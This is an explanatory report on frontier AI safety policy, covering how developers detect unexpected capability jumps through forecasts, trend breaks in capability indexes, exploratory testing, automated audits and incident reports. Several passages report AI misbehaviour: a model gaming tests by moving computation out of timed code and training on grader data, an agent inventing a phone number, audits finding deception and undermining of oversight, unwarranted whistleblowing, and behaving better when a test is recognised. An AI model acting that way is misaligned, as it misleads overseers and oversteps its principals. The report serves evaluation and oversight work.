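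Anthropic also consulted expert forecasters when it decided which capabilities to include in that policy. Forecasters' advice may improve the list of hazards, but a developer that wants to use their judgement in a trigger has to ask them for numerical forecasts and record how accurate those forecasts were.

According to Pistillo, a draft of the EU's code of practice called for best-effort estimates of when risks would arise, for example as "ranges or probability distributions". A company could use such an estimate as a trigger. If it gave a 5% chance that its models would reach a threshold before 2028, and a test in 2027 found that one had, it would have good reason to re-examine both the model and its other forecasts.

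Vague thresholds make it difficult to judge whether a forecast has come true. Pistillo notes that reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI's beta framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with biological or chemical weapons. They could also disagree about whether a forecast that a model would provide such assistance had come true. A forecast such as "novices who use the model will complete at least 30% more steps of this laboratory task" would be easier to check.

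OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are a partial example of good practice. The company fixed the task and the method, made its predictions before training ended, and reported one case where the model fell short of them. But its account omits where it registered the predictions and whether any outsider could see them, so readers have to trust the company about the timing. The account also includes no interval for the predictions and no result that would have led to further testing. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

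### How to avoid ever being surprised

A developer can follow a forecasting rule and still keep its trigger from ever firing. In the planning example, it could give an interval from 5% to 95%, which would contain almost any result. It could also predict 60% instead of 40%, so that a score of 61% would make the forecast look excellent. Or it could base the forecast on strong elicitation and then run the test with weak tools. These choices need not be dishonest; for example, forecasters who remember being wrong may give wider intervals the next time.

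An outsider can't easily tell from one result whether a developer has made its forecast interval too wide, so developers need a track record. If 90% intervals are well calibrated and the results are independent, there is a 12% chance that 20 out of 20 results will fall inside their intervals. It takes 29 forecasts for the chance of a perfect record to drop below 5%. Because benchmark results tend to move together, showing that the intervals are too wide would take even more forecasts. Intervals that are much too narrow are easier to spot, because well-calibrated intervals would miss five or more of 20 independent results only about 4% of the time.

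Forecasters can also use a score that penalises unnecessary width. For a 90% interval, a common version adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. An interval from 5% to 95% always scores at least 90 points. If the developer's honest interval is 30% to 52%, it will score slightly less than 30 points on average, including penalties for occasional misses. In a single test with a result of 61%, however, the honest interval scores 202 points and the wide one scores 90. A company should therefore judge its forecasters on many forecasts, or they will learn to widen their intervals after the first large error.

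The score doesn't prevent someone from deliberately predicting a high result for one important test. As a check, the developer could start from a simple public method, such as the release-date trend Pimpale and colleagues used, and explain in writing why it expects a higher result. An independent group could make its own forecast from the same information. The developer could also give its forecasts to an outside auditor before testing begins, which would prove when it made them without revealing its plans to competitors.

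The rest of the framework can also discourage forecasts that are too high or too low. If a high forecast requires a company to prepare stronger safeguards, as it did under OpenAI's beta framework, forecasters have a reason not to exaggerate. If they predict too little progress, the company may have to do an extra assessment. These two pressures offset each other only when a model is close to a threshold for a listed hazard. For a general planning test with no safeguards attached, a high forecast has no downside for the company.

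A forecast trigger can miss a large change even when the forecast is honest and accurate. Suppose the last fully assessed model scored 40%, the developer predicts 78% for the next one, and the model scores 80%. The score has doubled, but it is too close to the forecast to set off the trigger, so the developer still needs a rule that compares the new model with the last one it assessed. The forecast trigger is more useful for smaller changes that the developer can't explain. If a minor update was forecast to score between 37% and 45% but scores 48%, the gain is too small to set off a comparison rule that requires ten points. The score is still outside the forecast range, so the forecast trigger would prompt someone to investigate what caused the improvement.

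## Watching for breaks in the overall rate of progress

A trend trigger compares the recent rate of progress across a series of models with the earlier rate, whereas a forecast trigger compares one model's results with a prediction. If ability has risen by about the same amount each year and then starts to rise twice as fast, a developer's testing schedule and safety buffers may no longer be adequate, even if each new model looks like an ordinary improvement on the last.

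To measure the rate of progress, a developer needs a scale that covers several years of models. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough, because early models score close to zero and the best models often approach the maximum within a year or two.

### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI uses their method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, and assumes that

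score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The table shows the predicted scores on two hypothetical benchmarks, both with α = 4.

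| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 2) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 3.0 | 98% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 99.8% | 88% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easier benchmark, as do the two weakest on the harder one. A model in the middle gets informative scores on both, so the method can put the two benchmarks on the same scale.

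A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, yet the capability of frontier models still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The trend is steady enough to serve as a baseline for a trend trigger.

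A single number can't describe everything a model does. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The number also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, although the questions would be the same.

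### How to detect a change of slope

To look for a break, Ho and colleagues fit two connected straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models over time. A fitting algorithm sets the date at which the lines meet. They count an acceleration as detected if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor, such as 2.

Tests of this procedure used simulated data, where the timing of any acceleration was known. With a moderate amount of noise, the procedure could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if it affected all models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, while the size of the acceleration made little difference. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

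Two to three months may be optimistic for a single company. The simulation's example settings include 600 models over ten years, or about five a month, so the method would have had 10 to 15 new models in that time. A developer that tracks only its own best models may get one or two. Even a three-month delay matters when the rate of progress has doubled, because models make six months' worth of ordinary progress before anyone notices.

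The method also produces many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period they observed. Suppose a developer runs 100 checks, ten of them during a real acceleration, and the method detects all ten. At the average rate, it will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 checks, so fewer than one alarm in four will be real. Ho and colleagues recommended using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

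On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it, a ratio of 1.95. A trigger set at exactly 2 would not have fired, even though reasoning models, one of the largest recent changes in how developers build AI, arrived after the break. The researchers also had more than a year of later results when they identified the break. Someone extending the existing trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, but would have had little evidence of a break at the time.

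### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind do if progress speeds up

Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses the rate of progress in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities and finds it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, is substantially responsible. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

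As in the 2025 policy, a doubled rate means two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's new example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined increase of 9x, so a doubled rate would mean about 81x in a year. This also doubles the slope on Ho and colleagues' scale, where capability rises with the logarithm of compute. By their central estimate, 9x adds about 0.37 units and 81x about 0.74.

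The baseline has become more demanding. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in capabilities. Under the current wording, the new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

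If the rate Ho and colleagues report for the period before April 2024 is a fair stand-in for the old baseline, the rate since then has almost met the numerical part of the old test. But if Anthropic uses the later rate as its baseline, capability would have to rise by nearly 1.4 units a year to meet it.

In July 2026, Anthropic also excluded from the threshold cases in which AI speeds up research but other sources of progress weaken. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year. Without AI tools it would now rise by only 7, but the tools bring it back to 14. AI has doubled what the rate would otherwise be, but overall progress hasn't accelerated, so the model doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

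Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework keeps the looser rule from its 2025 version, which lets the company test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. For example, if the company set an alert threshold eight months of normal progress below a dangerous level and tested every six months, it would have at least two months to respond. If the rate of progress doubled, a model could make the same progress in four months and pass the dangerous level between tests.

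The framework specifies no index or rate, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the company. But its response suits the problem well, because faster progress uses up a safety buffer whatever the cause. Anthropic's clause applies only when automation is a plausible cause, so a breakthrough by human researchers could double the rate of progress without crossing the threshold.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

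Anthropic began reporting slope measurements in April 2026, in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It built its own version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It considered only each model's strongest configuration and left out models that did not advance Anthropic's frontier. It then tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the model chosen.

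The range is wide partly because the later slope depends on very few models. Suppose an index normally rises by r points a year, and the latest model is J points above the trend. If a developer measures the later slope from a model on the trend t years earlier, the ratio is

1 + J / (r × t)

With a normal rate of 14 points a year and a model 6 points above the trend, the choice of starting point makes a large difference.

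| Start of the later period | Ratio of later slope to earlier slope |
|---|---|
| 2 months before the new model | 3.6 |
| 6 months before | 1.9 |
| 12 months before | 1.4 |

A trigger set at 2 fires only with the most recent starting point. A developer that can choose the starting point after seeing the result can therefore often choose whether the trigger fires.

Anthropic checked whether the bend was just an effect of its method. It repeated the calculation with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It also repeated it for earlier release dates, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score.

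Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but gave four reasons to conclude that AI had not doubled the rate of progress. The most direct was that it could trace the gains to human research. The researchers involved said they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail than it published, but said this was the evidence it was least able to support publicly. Readers must therefore rely heavily on the company's account, and the researchers may have some reason to credit their own ideas rather than AI.

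Another reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. This is a fair point about the cause of the bend, but it also means the index lags seriously. If a model begins to accelerate research, the index will show it only after the company has built one or more successors.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs compute to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises with a constant power of productivity, a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3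 times as fast.

Finally, Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

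The bend led to a closer investigation, as a trigger should, but Anthropic mainly asked whether AI had caused the acceleration. To find an unlisted ability, its staff would also have needed to ask what the model could do that its predecessors could not.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave some evidence that the bend might not last. Anthropic reported that it was about 1 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not advance the frontier and had no direct effect on the slope ratio. Anthropic continued to report the trajectory for Claude Opus 4.8, and its card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on it. In September 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low for Mythos 5.1, which it judged to be much less capable than its human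 researchers and engineers.

### METR's time horizon as a second signal

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, tests the model on those tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If horizons double every seven months and then start doubling every four, progress has become 7/4, or 1.75, times as fast.

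METR's researchers identified a possible change of exactly this size in 2024, close to the ratio of 1.95 that Ho and colleagues found for the same year. This agreement makes it less likely that either result came from one group's choice of tasks. However, the two measures are not independent. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A second signal that usually moves with the first helps confirm a general acceleration, but is less likely to reveal a narrow ability that the first misses.

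METR's measure became hard to interpret in 2026 because too few of its tasks were still difficult for models. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considered measurements above that unreliable with its existing tasks. When a test has only five very long tasks, solving one more raises the measured success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Adding tasks is slow and expensive because a skilled person needs a full working week to complete one 40-hour task.

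By June, the results also depended on how METR scored attempts in which a model cheated, meaning it got a good score without doing the task as intended. Mythos Preview did this in two of Anthropic's own tests. In one, it moved its calculations to a part of the program the test did not time. In the other, it found the data the grader used and trained a forecasting model on it.

Suppose a model passes six out of ten long tasks, but cheats on three of those six. If testers count the cheating as success, the model passes 60% of the tasks, and its time horizon appears longer than these tasks. If they count it as failure, the model passes 30%. If they exclude the three tasks where it cheated, it passes three out of seven, or 43%. Under either of the last two rules, its time horizon appears shorter than the tasks. Whether a trend trigger fires could therefore depend on the scoring rule.

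### The gap between cyber results and the general index

The Epoch index still gave readings in 2026, but they showed little change in the overall rate of progress. The index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is about 1.1 times the trend since September 2024, which Epoch AI estimated at 14 points a year, so even a trigger set at 1.5 times the trend would not have fired.

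Cybersecurity results rose much faster than expected during the same period. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two models were well above its cyber trends. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced a separate index based on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploiting known software weaknesses. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

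A developer that relied only on the change in Epoch AI's general index between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would have had no reason to re-examine either model. Comparing two endpoints can also hide a jump between them if slower progress follows. More frequent readings would help reveal such a jump, but a general index could still dilute a gain in one area.

Only one of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' original set, Cybench, was a dedicated cybersecurity test. In a simple average across all 38, a model seven months ahead on Cybench and exactly on trend elsewhere would be less than six days ahead overall. The index isn't a simple average, but a single benchmark still has little influence on the overall score of a model tested on many others.

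Saturated benchmarks weaken the signal further. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench challenges ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time, so a far better model could not have scored higher. Early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look about as capable as Mythos Preview, partly because of saturation and partly because some testers had used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the gap became clear only after researchers released harder benchmarks and tested the version that Anthropic had given partners in April. Epoch AI published its cyber index on 11 June, about two months after partners received that version.

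Even the cyber index gave little information about how well models find unknown weaknesses, because no suitable benchmark had room for further improvement. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on finding vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model.

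Some general indexes might have caught Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, 5.8 points above the trend equals about five months of normal progress, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills alone. Anthropic had many more benchmarks, and the model had improved in several areas at once. A similar advance in only one skill would be harder for a trend trigger to catch.

Anthropic recognised the danger through its cyber tests and gave access only to selected partners, although its policy has no capability threshold for cyberattack. A developer can get similar warnings by keeping a separate index for each area, or by checking for benchmarks on which a model scores much higher than its general capability predicts. But separate indices would produce more false alarms, just as separate forecasts do. If five independent indices each had a 38% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one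 false alarm would be 91%. The developer would also need enough benchmarks in each area, and Epoch AI could build its cyber index only because researchers already considered cyberattack a danger worth measuring.

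## Searching for capabilities that nobody listed

No index, benchmark or forecast covers an ability that nobody has thought of. Testers can find it only through exploratory testing, which means trying out a model without a fixed list of what to look for.

Unlike a benchmark, which scores a model on tasks chosen in advance, exploratory testing produces a list of things testers found the model could do. There is usually no number to compare with a limit, so the discovery has to serve as the trigger. The signal is a tester's finding, and the baseline is what people already knew the model could do. The firing rule is someone's judgement that the finding is new and important enough to examine more closely.

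Few published safety tests work this way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks, with tests fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers had already anticipated, and 5 covered problems that are well documented in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests. Only 2 looked for risks that nobody had foreseen, and they found unexpected behaviour, such as herding among interacting models. The review covers only benchmarks, so companies may do more of this kind of searching in private.

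### Experts and long real-world tasks

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to look for problems with the model, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. They came from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. This is open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack or probe a system in whatever way they think might work. OpenAI used some of the results to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those about making hazardous chemicals.

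An expert can recognise a dangerous answer that a general tester would take for ordinary chemistry. But experts are most likely to find problems in their own fields, so choosing them is a kind of listing. OpenAI also published examples of what the experts found, but not the share of suspected abilities that proved real.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which testers give an AI agent a long, messy task, often in the real world, and then read the logs of what it did. They run only a few such tasks, and they may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are studying.

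In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable intervention, when it lost track of where some credentials were stored. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 was spent on developing the app. Almost all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs also recorded behavior that no one had set out to test. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers and changed how it worked to use less computation.

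The published app is good evidence that the agent had the ability, but testers can't tell much about its reliability from one success. With only one attempt, they can't rule out a true success rate as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. They can also easily miss an unreliable ability, because they make so few attempts.

Open-world evaluations are the best of the methods here for finding abilities that take weeks of work or need real tools. Each has cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. Anthropic's test of whether its agents could build a C compiler cost about $20,000. Judging the results takes time and expertise, and the logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (pieces of words), so reviewers may overlook something important. The findings also depend on the choice of task, so a team that always chooses software projects will learn mostly about software abilities.

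### Letting one model invent tasks for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed the choice of task to a model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be the same model. The process repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
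2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes the instructions and the scoring program. If a task has no single right answer, GPT-4o judges the result.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

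Lu and colleagues ran the process for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% |

Sonnet found more than twice as many tasks for GPT-4o as GPT-4o found for itself, including unusual ones such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Sonnet may have been less strict rather than better at exploring, because the scientist also decides which of its own proposals are new. The list depends heavily on which model does the searching, and Lu and colleagues suggest using several. Even after 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals for itself still counted as new, so the search was far from complete.

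People recruited through an online survey platform checked the tasks from the first pair and considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic scores largely matched the scores these people gave, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that the scoring caught. If the two shares were equal, about one in seven reported successes would be false. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the automatic judge leaned towards accepting wrong answers.

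Agreement was lowest on very difficult tasks, where a worrying new ability is most likely to appear. Even one of the published highlights looks doubtful. Lu and colleagues present GPT-4o's description of a solid, based on three drawings, as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The drawings seem to show a pyramid on top of a block, but GPT-4o described a plain pyramid and gave it two different heights.

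The search costs about $0.10 for each task created. The full run on GPT-4o therefore cost between $130 and $500, depending on whether the discarded proposals count as tasks created. For the price of one C compiler experiment, a developer could create about 200,000 tasks. But all of them would be short text exercises with a single exchange, so the method as tested can't find abilities that need tools, images or days of work.

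The novelty filter also checks only whether a task differs from others in the archive, so a new kind of word puzzle passes. A developer needs to know what the latest version can do that the last fully assessed one couldn't, and could find out by running the same archive on both versions and picking out the tasks that only the new one solves. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison between GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama3-8B, and found the largest gaps in tasks with several steps of reasoning. The developer should also start a fresh search with the new version, because tasks designed around the old one may all be too easy to reveal an advance.

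A more basic limit is that the scientist and the judge must understand what they are looking at. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that an evaluator can certify only the distinctions it can draw, however hard it tries to elicit the model's abilities. It cites evidence that automatic judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. This is a particular problem when GPT-4o invents the tasks, attempts them and judges the answers.

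Later work has extended the approach in two directions. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a subject into separate capabilities and write tasks for each. In mathematics this produced 78 capabilities and more than 8,500 tasks, and the system then chose the most informative capabilities to test. This covers one subject in detail, but someone has to name the subject first. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. Its system keeps generating "interestingly new" task families, taking into account how difficult the previous task was. It could therefore keep up with an improving model, although the novelty of its tasks still depends on what the generating model rates as interesting.

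### Automated audits of behaviour

A model may also reveal an unlisted danger by doing something nobody asked it to do. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates the search for such behaviour. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and documents, and talks to the model under test. If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model scores each conversation on 36 scales, and the researcher reads the most interesting transcripts.

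Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. The trial brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. Most of the scales measure a particular behaviour. The most useful for finding unexpected behaviour are the few, such as "needs attention", that let the judge flag something no other scale covers.

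Whistleblowing shows how a finding can lead to closer examination. Several models passed information about apparent wrongdoing to outsiders when the scenario gave them the means to do so and instructions to act on their own. Anthropic had seen this behaviour in earlier audits and designed controlled tests to find the cause. In versions where the company had done nothing wrong, the models still sometimes reported it, even for pouring clean water into the ocean. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were partly responding to the kind of story they seemed to be in, which it couldn't have learned from the original transcripts.

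The scores are rough. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 appeared to judge OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. Anthropic also says the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the seeds invite the behaviour being scored. If a model scores higher than its predecessor, a developer could reasonably treat that as a reason to read the transcripts, but not as a measure of how often the behaviour occurs.

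Anthropic used Petri to rebuild an experiment in about 15 minutes that had originally taken more than an afternoon. However, people still have to supply the ideas, because the models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Petri's auditor model also can't convincingly simulate complex software or specialised work that it doesn't understand. Petri therefore searches widely around the concerns of the people who wrote its seed instructions, but is less likely to find something none of them considered.

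Models that recognise a test are another problem, since they may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and a filter that rejects unrealistic behaviour by the auditor. Together, the filter and more realistic seeds reduced how often Claude models showed signs of recognising the test by a median of about 47%. The greater realism also led some models to overlook opportunities for bad behaviour, which now appeared later and among more mundane material. A low score may therefore mean only that the model missed those opportunities.

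Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026, and version 3.0 appeared at the same time. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Petri can find something odd and Bloom can then measure it, much like a trigger followed by an assessment.

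Researchers need models with known flaws to learn how much an audit misses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers planted such flaws to test their automated auditors. An agent that investigated a model freely found the planted flaw in only 13% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 75% chance of finding it at least once, but someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, for comparing auditing tools. Planted flaws are still easier to study than natural ones, because their designers know the right answer.

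### Looking at real use and inside the model

Users try things that testers don't think of, so their conversations can reveal abilities that no test covered. Anthropic's Clio tool looks for patterns in these conversations without having staff read them individually. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries. The system then describes each group without private details, and staff see only the descriptions of groups large enough to protect individual users.

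A new or fast-growing group could trigger a re-examination. If thousands of people suddenly began using a model to negotiate debts, for example, staff could test how persuasive it had become. But the privacy protection also hides rare cases, so three people who had discovered how to do something dangerous would probably not form a visible group. The groups show what people ask for, which is only indirect evidence of what the model does well. Clio also can't help before release, when nobody outside the company is using the model.

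Researchers can avoid this delay by comparing the internals of two models. They can train a separate system to break down the activity inside both models into a shared set of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable idea or pattern. A feature that is active only in the newer model may point to something that model learned since the last assessment. Researchers then look at the texts that activate the feature and design a test for the ability they suspect.

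Comparing two models' internal features could reveal a change that no scenario had brought out. Anthropic's researchers found that tools for examining a model's internals and searching its training data were key to success in one of the tests with planted flaws. But a feature is only a clue to what a model can do. A model may have a feature for lock-picking because it has read about it, without being able to explain how to open a particular lock. A new ability may also come from a new combination of old features, in which case the comparison may show nothing unusual. The method sometimes marks a feature as new when both models have it, and outsiders can't use the method unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

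### What policies ask developers to search for

OpenAI's 2023 framework included a section on "unknown unknowns". OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep assessing whether to add new categories. Besides testing models for the listed hazards, staff would follow new research and watch for misuse. The framework did not require them to run a particular kind of exploratory test, or to do so before each release.

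OpenAI removed the section in April 2025 and began tracking a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either immediate or irreversible. It also created research categories for risks that did not yet meet these criteria, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests). OpenAI can use these categories for a danger it doesn't yet know how to measure, but only after someone has identified it.

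The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change. In his view, OpenAI now planned to revise its framework once an unknown risk became known, which is very different from treating unknown risks as a threat in themselves. He thought the new framework assumed that OpenAI could list every way things might go wrong and deal with each in turn. This might work for models whose actions people can anticipate, but he did not expect it to work for a system more capable than its developers.

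In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal of the category. He wrote in a footnote that it "never made sense" and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway, but he gave no evidence for the second claim. He approved of the new research categories but doubted that OpenAI had a plan for models that undermine their own safeguards.

The two positions can be reconciled. Nobody can define a "high" level of an unknown risk, so unknown risks fit poorly alongside categories such as cybersecurity, which had four defined levels. A promise that doesn't say who must search, how long for, or by what date is also easy to neglect. These problems justify a more specific duty to search, but they don't answer Mowshowitz's concern that a list will leave something out. OpenAI could have replaced the section with a set amount of exploratory testing for every frontier model.

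Google DeepMind still promises to look for risks beyond those on its list. In the April 2026 version of its framework, it says its continuing research considers a wide range of risks, using sources such as internal experts, its own risk classifications and outside studies. It says it will keep assessing whether other areas could pose significant or severe risks and update its approach "as appropriate". However, the framework presents this as part of the company's general research and doesn't require each new model to pass such an assessment before the company accepts its risks.

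The European Commission's code of practice goes further by making open-ended testing part of how companies evaluate a model. Companies look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities and emergent properties to better understand a systemic risk. This testing applies to systemic risks that the company has already identified, so a company could comply by searching freely within cybersecurity and never looking at anything unrelated. The code also doesn't set a minimum number of hours or tasks.

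### How a discovery reaches a decision

Exploratory testing can produce far more findings than managers can consider. Suppose an automated search yields 1,330 tasks, and three of them reveal a dangerous new ability. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others will pass on about 69 findings, of which fewer than three are dangerous. Checking them may cost much more than the search did. Once a tester confirms a dangerous finding, it has to be reported to someone with the power to delay a release.

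OpenAI's 2023 framework set out this route in unusual detail:

1. The Preparedness team, which carried out the testing, watched for unknown risks. It or any other team could propose a new category in the monthly report.
2. The proposal had to include new wording for the framework and the evidence for and against the change.
3. The Safety Advisory Group assessed it, and the group's chair sent it to the company's leadership with possible next steps.
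4. The leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

The team could ask for a faster process if a severe risk developed quickly. But to justify this, it would need some idea of how severe the risk was, which might not be clear until a closer examination. Without the faster process, something a tester found on 3 March might not be reported until the end of the month, after the model's release on 20 March. The framework's automatic limits on deployment wouldn't prevent this, because they applied only to the listed categories. The leadership could still choose to delay the release.

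Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment, so a tester needed to convince only one person that a finding deserved a closer look, without having to propose a new category of risk. However, the policy did not oblige the officer to respond to a tester's discovery. Under the European code, by contrast, the results of open-ended testing contribute to the company's formal decision on whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable.

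Outside testers may need to warn someone other than the model's developer. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their experiment four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon be able to flood the App Store with submissions. Apple could act on this whether or not the model's developer considered it a safety problem. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that independent testers often find things that a company's own teams miss when they focus on known threats.

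A developer could make the internal route more dependable without specifying in advance what testers might find. If a second tester reproduced a finding, and the last fully assessed model had failed at the same task, the finding would go to a named officer within two working days. The officer would have to order a closer examination or record a reason for not doing so before the release could go ahead. An auditor could later check whether any rejected findings had turned out to matter.

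## Incidents, misuse reports and outside findings as reasons to test again

Exploratory testing ends when the testers run out of time or ideas. Later events may show that they missed something. Someone may misuse the model, an agent may do something nobody told it to do, or an outside researcher may report a flaw. An event triggers new testing when it makes the developer's earlier argument for accepting the model's risks hard to believe, such as the argument that the model can't complete a cyberattack without expert help.

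### From an event to a new assessment

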